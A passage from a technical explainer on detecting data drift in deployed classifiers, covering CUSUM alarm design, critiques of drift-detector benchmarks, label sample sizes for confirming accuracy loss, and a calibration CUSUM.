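If the threshold is well set, an alarm means that the inputs probably differ from those in the reference period. The chance that accuracy has fallen depends on how often harmful changes occur. If a monitor averages one false alarm a year and also detects three real input changes a year, one of them harmful, only one alarm in four reflects a loss of accuracy. An alarm from the label-free running-risk test is stronger evidence because it implies that errors have risen beyond the tolerance, but this holds only if false flags have not become too common.

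The absence of an alarm is evidence that the monitored score hasn't risen, but it puts no upper limit on the error rate. If the CUSUM with one false alarm a year has raised no alarm for a week, an abrupt rise of one batch standard deviation at the start of that week is very unlikely, because the chart takes about four hours on average to detect one. But if every label in the two-class example were reversed, the error rate would be 90% and the chart would behave the same way.

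Even a test designed for harmful shifts leaves considerable doubt about whether one has occurred. Suppose the chance of a harmful shift is 10%, and the test detects half of such shifts, as in the census experiment. If the test raises no alarm, the chance falls only to about 5%. If the most likely failure is a change in the labels alone, the chance stays at 10%.

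## How well do these detectors do in benchmarks, and what do the benchmarks measure?

Most benchmarks measure how accurate a classifier stays when it retrains after every alarm. This accuracy is weak evidence about detection delay and false alarms, and it can favour a detector that raises alarms constantly.

### Accuracy after retraining

The usual test replays a recorded stream one input at a time. The classifier predicts each input's class and then learns from the true label. When the detector raises an alarm, the classifier discards what it has learned and starts again. The detector's score is the classifier's accuracy over the whole stream.

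Suppose the correct labels come in runs, ten times "up" and then ten times "down", and the inputs contain no useful information. This pattern never changes, so every alarm is false. Without alarms, the classifier learns that both labels are about equally common and is right about half the time. If the detector raises an alarm after every input, the classifier has only the latest label to learn from and repeats it, which is right nine times out of ten. Accuracy is therefore about 40 percentage points higher with a detector that raises every possible false alarm than with no detector.

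Real test streams also contain runs of the same label. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) found that repeating the previous label gives about 90% accuracy on a stream with 40 classes of outdoor objects (*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*). On most of their streams, the classifier became more accurate as the number of alarms rose, until it had too little data to learn from between restarts.

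Assis and Souza found the same bias when they tested ADWIN-U, which applies ADWIN to simple feature statistics. On a stream with one known change, ADWIN-U raised a single alarm close to it, while a KS test on the features also raised false alarms. But retraining after the KS test's alarms gave 91.6% accuracy, against 89.6% for ADWIN-U with kurtosis. Retraining on every example gave the highest accuracy on nine of their ten streams.

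### Counting the labels as well

To correct this bias, Assis and Souza propose a score that also counts the labels used for retraining, Balanced Accuracy by the Amount of Requested Labeled Data (BAR):

BAR = 2a(1 − r) / (a + 1 − r)

BAR is the harmonic mean of a and 1 − r, where a is the classifier's accuracy and r is the share of the stream for which the detector requests labels. A low value of either a or 1 − r sharply lowers the score.

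Suppose one detector leads to 90% accuracy but requests labels for 90% of the inputs, while another leads to 70% accuracy and requests 20%. Their scores are

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

2 × 0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 + 0.8) = 0.75

Accuracy alone favours the first detector, and BAR strongly favours the second.

But a detector can score well on BAR without ever raising an alarm. Such a detector requests no labels, so its score is 2a/(a + 1), where a is the classifier's accuracy. That is 0.67 even for a classifier that is right only half the time. In Assis and Souza's comparison, this baseline had the highest BAR on three of the ten streams and tied for the highest on a fourth. ADWIN-U with kurtosis had the best average rank, but its lead over the baseline was not statistically significant.

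BAR scores also differ little between detectors that request few labels. If two detectors lead to 90% accuracy, but one requests labels for 1% of inputs and the other for 3%, their scores are 0.943 and 0.934. In the running example, the second detector requests 200 more labels a day.

### The 2024 benchmark of detectors without labels

Lukats and colleagues reviewed 61 publications on detecting drift without labels. Only ten described a detector that needed no labels and gave enough detail to implement it reliably. The team tested seven of these on 11 real data streams. They left out the other three because two ran too slowly and one depended too much on chance.

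All ten detectors monitored the input features, not the deployed classifier's confidence, so the results do not directly show how well alarms on uncertainty scores work. D3 trains a classifier, but only to tell recent inputs from older ones. If that classifier succeeds, the inputs have probably changed.

The benchmark recommended three detectors, depending on the measure. IBDD, which looks at the mean squared difference between recent and reference data, gave the highest accuracy on five of the 11 streams. It can raise another alarm immediately after a restart, while the others first have to collect new data, so the bias towards frequent alarms probably helped it. D3 and SPLL, which estimates how likely recent inputs are under a model of the older ones, did best on a measure called lift-per-drift:

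lift-per-drift = (accuracy with the detector − accuracy without it) / number of alarms

This measure has the opposite bias. One alarm that raises accuracy from 50% to 60% scores 0.10, while ten alarms that raise it to 80% score 0.03. Lukats and colleagues still considered D3 and SPLL the most sensible first choices when little is known about the drift.

Only one of the 11 streams allowed a direct check of the alarms. It contains measurements of insects' wing beats, which change with temperature, and its makers arranged the data by temperature to create five abrupt changes. The benchmark scored detectors on this stream by the mean time ratio:

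mean time ratio = (mean time between false alarms / mean delay) × (1 − share of changes missed)

The table gives the results for four detectors, each with its best settings on this stream. BNDM tests each feature separately. The ratios for detectors that involve randomness are averages over repeated runs, so D3's ratio does not exactly match the one calculated from its other figures.

| Detector | Inputs between false alarms | Mean delay in inputs | Changes missed | Mean time ratio |
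|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 20,664 | 92 | 60% | 104.6 |
| BNDM | 4,927 | 146 | 0% | 33.7 |
| SPLL | 5,185 | 133 | 20% | 31.2 |
| IBDD | 2,451 | 211 | 40% | 7.0 |

D3 won by a wide margin because it raised so few false alarms, although it missed three of the five changes. At 10,000 inputs a day, it would still raise a false alarm about every two days. Operators who needed to catch every change would have preferred BNDM.

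The ratio is also undefined when a detector raises fewer than two false alarms, so it can't be used to score very good detectors. In two simulated streams with 30 changes each, BNDM found every change but raised too few false alarms to be scored.

Accuracy was a poor substitute for this direct check. Across the settings of each detector, the correlation between accuracy and the mean time ratio ranged from −0.47 to 0.47.

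### The 2026 evaluation of learner-based detectors

Learner-based detectors monitor how well a classifier performs, so most of them need labels. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) compared 15 methods, including ADWIN, an EWMA chart and four ensembles, which combine several classifiers. It also included D3, although D3 monitors the inputs instead.

The experiments used six synthetic streams and two real ones. Each synthetic stream had 40,000 inputs and three changes at known positions. The changes were either abrupt or spread over 1,000 inputs. After an alarm, one of two simple classifiers retrained on recent data. The only result reported is the classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

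The paper doesn't report delays or false alarms, although the known change positions would have made it possible to measure both. The detectors' AUCs barely differ. On the abrupt streams, all six window-based methods averaged 0.55 with the weaker classifier and 0.60 or 0.61 with the stronger one. Two quite different detectors, KSWIN and FTDD, have identical results on both real streams with both classifiers, which may be a coincidence of rounding or an error in the tables.

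The adaptive random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that replaces trees when they perform poorly, averaged 0.94 on the abrupt streams. On some streams, the simple classifiers stayed close to chance no matter which detector triggered their retraining, so the forest's advantage may come mainly from better learning, and its score does not show that it detects changes better. The result is useful to a team choosing a complete system that retrains itself, but not to one choosing an alarm.

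### Does the answer depend on the window?

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that drift detection is an ill-posed problem. A detector is supposed to compare the distributions at two points in time, but it can only compare samples collected over stretches of time. The result therefore depends on where the detector draws the boundary between the samples, which can leave old and new data mixed.

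In their example, the mean of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. If the boundary between the older and newer samples is near the start, the older sample describes the original distribution well, but the newer one mixes values from almost the entire rise. If the boundary is near the end, the older sample is the mixed one, and if it is in the middle, both are. When the rise is steady, the two sample means differ by about 5 wherever the boundary is, which is half the true change.

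Real streams seldom come with a record of when they changed, so researchers often take higher accuracy after retraining as evidence that a detector found a real change. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this a logical fallacy, because retraining on recent data can raise accuracy even when nothing has changed. They also object that a yes-or-no alarm gives operators very little information about what changed or whether it matters.

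Their experiments compared 22 methods on 11 real streams. Some methods restarted a simple classifier when ADWIN, D3 or another detector raised an alarm, and others restarted it at fixed intervals, usually every 60 inputs. Restarting at fixed intervals gave higher accuracy than ADWIN on eight streams with the simpler of two classifiers and on five with the other. On the insect stream with known abrupt changes, ADWIN was clearly more accurate with both classifiers (63% against 54%, and 61% against 40%).

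The choice of classifier mattered more than the detector. An ordinary random forest with no detector, retrained at fixed intervals on all the data so far, had one of the best median ranks. The adaptive random forest did slightly better overall, but it could learn after every input. When the researchers limited it to the ordinary forest's update schedule, it lost on every stream to at least one of two ordinary forests, one trained on all past data and the other only on recent data.

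These results are good evidence against using a detector to schedule retraining when labels are plentiful. They do not apply to a bank that waits months for its labels, because all these methods need a label for every input they train on. Gower-Winter and colleagues write that their findings do not make drift detection pointless.

The window argument is also weaker against a monitor with a fixed healthy reference, which does not have to find a boundary between old and new data because the operators chose the reference in advance. In the bell-curve example, a reference frozen before the rise begins has a mean of 0, and a recent window covering the last ten steps has a mean of about 9.5, so the monitor measures nearly the whole change instead of half of it.

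Whether recent scores come from the same distribution as the reference is also a well-defined question. Operators can check an alarm against new scores that were not used to raise it. If the new input type still makes up 5% of traffic the next day, the daily mean should be about ten standard deviations above normal. This check needs no labels, but like the alarm, it shows only that the scores have changed.

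The reference data comes from a window of time, so a reference from January may make ordinary summer traffic look like drift. The new check can't correct this because it uses the same reference. Recent data can also mix different periods. A CUSUM has the same problem even though it has no explicit window, because its sum combines batches from different times. The choice of reference and memory therefore determines which changes the monitor can detect, and operators should make it deliberately and record it.

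### What the test streams cannot show

The exact time of a change is usually unknown because nobody controls or records its cause. A bank, for example, has no exact record of when criminals changed their methods. The insect data is an exception because researchers controlled the temperature in the trap, so they knew when each change happened.

Researchers often use synthetic abrupt changes because they avoid this problem. The change has one known starting point, so the delay is easy to calculate. With gradual drift, it is unclear whether to measure the delay from the first altered input, the midpoint or the end. Lukats and colleagues left gradual changes out of their simulated streams because they lacked a suitable measure, although the IBM loss function described earlier is an attempt to provide one. If a stream drifts all the time, any alarm can count as correct, so false alarms cannot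 be measured. Many standard generators also change only the labels, so they cannot test label-free alarms.

Short streams also make false alarm rates hard to measure. The insect stream has 52,848 inputs, or about five days of traffic in the running example. Even if it contained no changes, a monitor with an ARL0 of one year would have a 99% chance of raising no false alarm on it, and a monitor with an ARL0 of 30 days would have an 84% chance. The test could hardly distinguish between the two, although the second raises 12 times as many false alarms.

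The amount of unchanged data needed to verify an ARL0 follows from the number of false alarms it produces. Suppose the times between false alarms are roughly exponential, and the monitor restarts after each one. With N false alarms, the estimated ARL0 has a relative standard error of about 1/√N. To be within 20% of the true value with 95% confidence, the test needs

1.96/√N = 0.20, so N ≈ 96

For an ARL0 of one year, or 36,500 batches, this takes about 96 years of unchanged data:

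96 × 36,500 ≈ 3.5 million batches, or 350 million inputs

The longest stream in the 2024 benchmark has 829,201 inputs, less than 0.3% of the number required. Accepting a standard error of 20% instead of a 95% margin reduces the requirement to 25 false alarms, but collecting them would still take 25 years.

No single deployment can supply this much healthy data, so the check needs simulation or data from many sites. A hundred hospitals running the same monitor would provide 100 years of monitoring in one year, if their traffic stayed healthy and their false alarms were independent. The alarms would not be independent if, for example, a shared software update triggered them at all the hospitals at once.

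### What a fair comparison reports

A fair comparison sets every detector to the same ARL0, because otherwise a detector can look faster only because its threshold is lower. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* examines how late detectors report changes and how many false alarms they raise. These measures are much closer to what operators need than accuracy after retraining.

Researchers should set these thresholds on separate data. The 2024 benchmark tried 72 combinations of settings for IBDD and 16 for SPLL, then reported the best result for each detector. Operators cannot choose settings based on changes that have not happened yet, and a detector tried with more combinations is more likely to score well by luck.

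The comparison should report the distribution of delays as well as the average. A detector with a 1 in 20 chance of raising an alarm at each batch after a change has an average delay of 20 batches, but half of its alarms come within 14 batches and about one in 20 takes more than 58. Another detector with the same average might nearly always take between 15 and 25 batches, which would be much better if long delays are harmful.

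The test changes should vary in speed and size, because the best detector for one change can be the wrong choice for another. For example, a CUSUM with a small allowance is slower to detect the abrupt change but faster to detect the 30-day ramp, so using a benchmark with only abrupt changes would lead to the wrong allowance for slow drift. For gradual changes, the benchmark results should include when the delay is measured from and how far the scores had moved when the alarm fired.

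Benchmarks should count a change as missed if the detector raises no alarm within a fixed time limit, such as 30 days, and should report missed changes beside the delays. Suppose one detector finds ten changes, five after 10 batches and five after 100, so its average delay is 55 batches. A second detector finds only the first five, also after 10 batches. It looks more than five times faster if the average leaves out the changes it missed. The time limit should be short compared with the ARL0, or some of the alarms counted as detections will be false alarms that happened to follow a change.

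A single score hides these trade-offs. *Computational Performance of Semi- and Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* (Werner, Sepehri Rad and colleagues) presents results as Pareto fronts, which keep every option that no other option beats on all measures. For alarms, a chart for each speed of drift could plot the 95th percentile of detection delay against the share of missed changes at a fixed ARL0.

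## How would a complete alarm be designed, and what follows when it sounds?

A complete alarm for the running example needs two CUSUMs, because no single allowance suits both an abrupt change and a slow drift. It also needs a plan for responding when it sounds, and a small supply of true labels to detect changes that the scores cannot show.

### Settings for the running example

The score is 1 minus the top-class probability, which the classifier already produces, averaged over batches of 100 consecutive inputs. Fixing the number of inputs in each batch is safer than fixing the time it covers. If a fault reduced traffic to a quarter, a fixed-time batch would hold only 25 inputs, and the standard deviation of its mean would double. In the course notes *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) shows that this doubling makes a CUSUM with an ARL0 of 200 sound after about 15 steps, although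 the mean has not moved.

The healthy period is the first eight weeks after release. The team labels a random sample from those weeks to confirm that the error rate is about 10%, and checks whether neighbouring batches are correlated. According to Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 is enough to cut an ARL0 of 200 to 38.

The team will accept one false alarm a year, so each chart can average one every two years, an ARL0 of 73,000 batches. The fast chart has an allowance of 0.5 and the slow chart an allowance of 0.1. Siegmund's formula gives thresholds of 9.34 and 35.3 respectively, which the team should replace with values from simulation on its own healthy data. Both charts use the same batches and will sometimes raise the same false alarm, so the combined rate should be slightly below one a year.

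| Change | Fast chart (k = 0.5, h = 9.34) | Slow chart (k = 0.1, h = 35.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, new type at 20% of traffic | 3 batches | 9 batches |
| Abrupt, 5% | 19 batches | 40 batches |
| Abrupt, 2.5% | 110 batches | 88 batches |
| Abrupt, 1.25% | 1,480 batches | 220 batches |
| Abrupt, 0.75% | 6,340 batches | 530 batches |
| Abrupt, 0.5% | 13,900 batches | 1,330 batches |
| Ramp to 5% over 30 days | 1,080 batches | 630 batches |

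Sharing the budget delays the fast chart's alarm on the abrupt change to 5% by little more than one batch. The slow chart detects the ramp after just over six days, when the new type makes up about 1% of traffic.

This design can be expected to catch a new type of input within a week if it makes up at least about 0.75% of traffic, or 75 inputs a day, which raises the mean score from 0.100 to 0.10225. At 0.5%, the rise only equals the slow chart's allowance and an alarm takes about two weeks, while below 0.5% detection is mostly a matter of chance.

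Even eight weeks of healthy data leave some error in the baseline. If the estimated mean is too low by one standard error, about 0.0002, the slow chart's ARL0 falls from two years to one, and the fast chart's falls to about 1.6 years. The team would get roughly 1.6 false alarms a year, which seems tolerable but is a good reason not to shorten the healthy period.

### Finding the cause

When the alarm sounds, the team should start with the check that takes the least effort, which is to compare the share of missing values, the range of each feature and the model's version number with their values in the healthy period. A broken data feed can fill a field with zeros, change a unit or send the same records twice, and any of these can move the scores even when nothing in the world has changed.

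The next step is to estimate when the change began, so that investigators know which software updates or outside events to look at. The estimate is the batch after the CUSUM last stood at zero. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) derives this from the likelihood. Let ℓᵢ be the log-likelihood ratio of batch i. If the change came after batch ν and the alarm at batch n, the evidence for it is

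Σᵢ₌ν₊₁ⁿ ℓᵢ = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ ℓᵢ − Σᵢ₌₁^ν ℓᵢ

The first sum on the right is the same for every ν, so the best ν is the one at which the running total of the ratios was lowest. The CUSUM was last at zero when the running total most recently reached this minimum.

By a rough calculation, for an abrupt shift of one standard deviation, the estimated change point is the exact batch only a little more than a quarter of the time. About nine times in ten it is within eight batches, or two hours. Waiting for more data hardly improves the estimate, because only the batches close to the change carry much information about when it happened. In the simulations in *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022), the uncertainty about the location, measured in time steps, stayed about the same with longer data sets.

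For slow drift, the slow chart's last zero is the better guide because it typically falls several days before the alarm. But it marks when the drift became visible, not when it started, so investigators should search further back.

The size of the change is easy to overestimate. *Detecting A Single Change-point* calls this the winner's curse. Data sets that trigger a detection are disproportionately those in which chance has enlarged the difference. The fast CUSUM chart, for example, can sound only if z has averaged more than 0.5 since the chart was last at zero, so a true rise of 0.25 will always appear at least twice as large as it is. The first full day of batches after the alarm gives a fairer estimate, with a standard error of 0.1.

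People should then look at the most unusual recent inputs. Suppose again that half of the new inputs and 6% of healthy ones score above 0.40. After the abrupt change to 5%, the new type makes up about 30% of the inputs scoring above 0.40, so a reviewer who opens 50 of them will see about 15 of the new type. Fifty inputs drawn at random would contain two or three. After an alarm on the ramp, when the new type is at 1%, 50 high-scoring inputs would contain only about four of the new type, and a reviewer could easily miss what they have in common.

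### How many labels does the follow-up need?

Inputs that someone picked for their high scores cannot show whether the model as a whole has become less accurate. That takes a random sample. Suppose the team wants to tell an error rate of 15% from the healthy 10%, with a 5% chance of being misled by a healthy model and an 80% chance of recognising a bad one. The number of labels is

n = [1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.15 × 0.85)]² / 0.05² ≈ 250

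A healthy model would make about 25 errors on such a sample, and about 33 or more would point to a real rise. The team needs about 360 labels for a 90% chance of detecting the rise. Both figures assume that the 10% error rate is known exactly. If that rate is estimated from a labelled sample of the same size, each sample needs about 540 labels.

The sample should come from traffic that arrives after the alarm. Including inputs from before the change began would make the error rate look lower than it is.

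In the running example, though, 15% is out of reach. If the model misclassified every input of the new type, the error rate would still rise only to

0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 100% = 14.5%

If an alarm sounds on the ramp when the new type is at 1%, the error rate is 10.9% in the worst case. Telling 11% from 10% takes about 5,700 labels. The charts on the scores can therefore sound an alarm for changes too small to confirm with a random sample of ordinary size, so a clean result from 250 labels does not show that the alarm was false.

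Once reviewers can recognise the new type, labelling only those inputs takes far less work. If the type's scores of about 0.40 are well calibrated, the model is wrong on about 40% of these inputs. Thirteen labels are enough to distinguish that error rate from 10%, because the chance of four or more errors is 83% if the rate is 40% and 3% if it is 10%. Reviewers have to choose the 13 inputs by type, not by score or by whether the prediction looks wrong.

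### The calibration CUSUM

When labels keep arriving, a second stage of charts can use them. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) propose a CUSUM for calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often events happen. It suits this design well because it tracks the overconfidence gap, which charts on the scores cannot do. It can therefore catch a change in the labels even when the scores stay the same.

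The chart compares each probability p, from a model that sorts inputs into two classes, with an adjusted one:

g(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

Here δ multiplies the odds and γ raises them to a power. If both are 1, nothing changes. The operators choose the values that describe the failure they want to catch, such as γ = 1/2 for a model that has become overconfident. After each set of outcomes, the chart adds

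W = log(probability of the outcomes under g / probability under p)

and resets to zero when the sum turns negative, like any CUSUM.

For a prediction of 0.90 with γ = 1/2, the odds fall from 9 to 3, so g is 0.75. The chart adds log(0.75/0.90) = −0.18 if the prediction is right and log(0.25/0.10) = 0.92 if it is wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time at this level lowers the sum by 0.07 per prediction on average, while one that is right 75% of the time raises it by 0.09.

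At each step, the method calculates the alarm limit from the model's predicted probabilities. It draws thousands of sets of outcomes as if those probabilities were correct, updates a simulated CUSUM with each set, and places the limit so that a share α of these CUSUMs exceeds it. Only those that stay below the limit continue to the next step. The risk of a false alarm is therefore α at every step, however the mix of easy and hard inputs changes.

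With α = 0.005, which should give an ARL0 of 200, the simulated ARL0 ranged from 205 to 234. When the true odds were half or double the predicted odds, or the model was over- or underconfident by a γ of 1/2 or 2, the chart took 28 to 43 steps to sound the alarm with one outcome per step and 16 to 20 with three. In all of these runs, the operators had guessed the failure correctly.

Franck and colleagues then trained a network to tell vehicles from animals in small photographs. Its raw confidence scores were too extreme. Under their fitted correction, a score of 0.99 for "vehicle" meant a probability of only about 0.66. The CUSUM rose without limit on the uncorrected scores, so a team has to correct the probabilities before starting the chart. With corrected probabilities, and with every kind of object included in training, the chart raised no alarm over 7,500 images.

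In the second test, the network had never seen birds or aeroplanes. The chart raised no alarm during the first 3,500 images, which contained neither. From image 3,501, half of the images showed a bird or an aeroplane, and the alarm came at image 3,533, after about 16 of these. This was a very large and sudden change, and the team acknowledges that new kinds of object would usually appear only now and then, which would lengthen the delay. The periods without alarms are also weak evidence about the false-alarm rate. That rate was set at α = 0.00001, but a chart with ten times that rate would still have raised no alarm over 3,500 images about 70% of the time.

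Four charts used different values of δ and γ, and only two detected the birds and aeroplanes. Operators who cannot predict the direction of the failure need several charts that share the false-alarm budget.

If the new type of input has calibrated scores of 0.40, the model makes more mistakes but its probabilities stay correct, so the calibration chart doesn't detect the change. The charts on the scores do, which is the main reason to run both stages.

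### When to restart, and when to accept a new reference

Franck and colleagues advise finding the cause of an alarm before correcting the probabilities again. They suggest asking whether someone updated the model without recalibrating it, whether conditions such as the season or time of day differ from those in training, and whether new kinds of object have appeared. What happens to the charts on the scores also depends on the answers.

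If the alarm was false, or the team has repaired the broken feed that caused it, the team resets the sums to zero and keeps the reference. Quality engineers often restart the sum at half its threshold instead of zero, in case the repair did not work. If the one-standard-deviation shift is still there, the fast chart sounds again after 10 or 11 batches rather than 19. If the stream is healthy, this head start adds only about a 0.5% chance of an immediate false alarm.

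A retrained model produces different scores, so it always needs a new reference. The change-point model can monitor the scores during the new healthy period because it needs no reference.

The hard case is a real change that looks harmless, such as a lasting rise in new customers. The team should accept a new reference only if it knows the cause, the labeled error rate on the new inputs is acceptable, and the scores have stopped moving, which matters most for slow drift.

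Suppose the team adopts the latest scores as its healthy reference after every alarm. On the ramp, the slow chart sounds after about 630 batches, when the mean score has risen by about 0.003. The team finds nothing dramatic, accepts the new level and restarts. Six days later the same thing happens. If the ramp continues for 120 days, this will happen about 19 times, and the new type will make up 20% of traffic. At each review, the team compares the latest data with data from only six days earlier. The error rate has risen by less than one percentage point in that time, which is far too little for 250 labels to reveal.

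Restarting the sum while keeping the old reference has the opposite effect. The alarms are annoying but accurate, and they become more frequent as the drift continues. By day 30, the fast chart sounds every 19 batches.

Franck and colleagues find that papers on drift detection usually use a running average as the healthy mean. Software built this way changes the reference automatically as new data arrive, so a team that reuses it should substitute its own frozen value.

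When a new reference is justified, the team should keep the original reference and limit the total distance between the two. With a limit of 0.0075, the first two resets on the ramp would pass and the third would trigger a full review with labels.

### Labels when no alarm sounds

Some harmful changes leave the uncertainty scores unchanged, so the team also has to label a random sample on a schedule. The sample must include inputs with low uncertainty scores, because only those inputs can reveal confident mistakes. Koebler and colleagues request labels only when a label-free estimate becomes uncertain, which saves work on gradual shifts but does not replace scheduled labeling.

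A monthly test on 250 labels would detect a rise from 10% to 15% about 80% of the time, but twelve such tests a year at the 5% significance level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance to 5% for the whole year, the team needs a stricter significance level and about 480 labels a month, or 16 of each day's 10,000 inputs. The calibration CUSUM can use the same labels as they arrive instead of waiting for the end of the month.

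For loans that default months after approval, even this sample shows how the model performed months ago. Experts can shorten that delay by judging a few recent cases by hand, provided they do not see the model's answer first.
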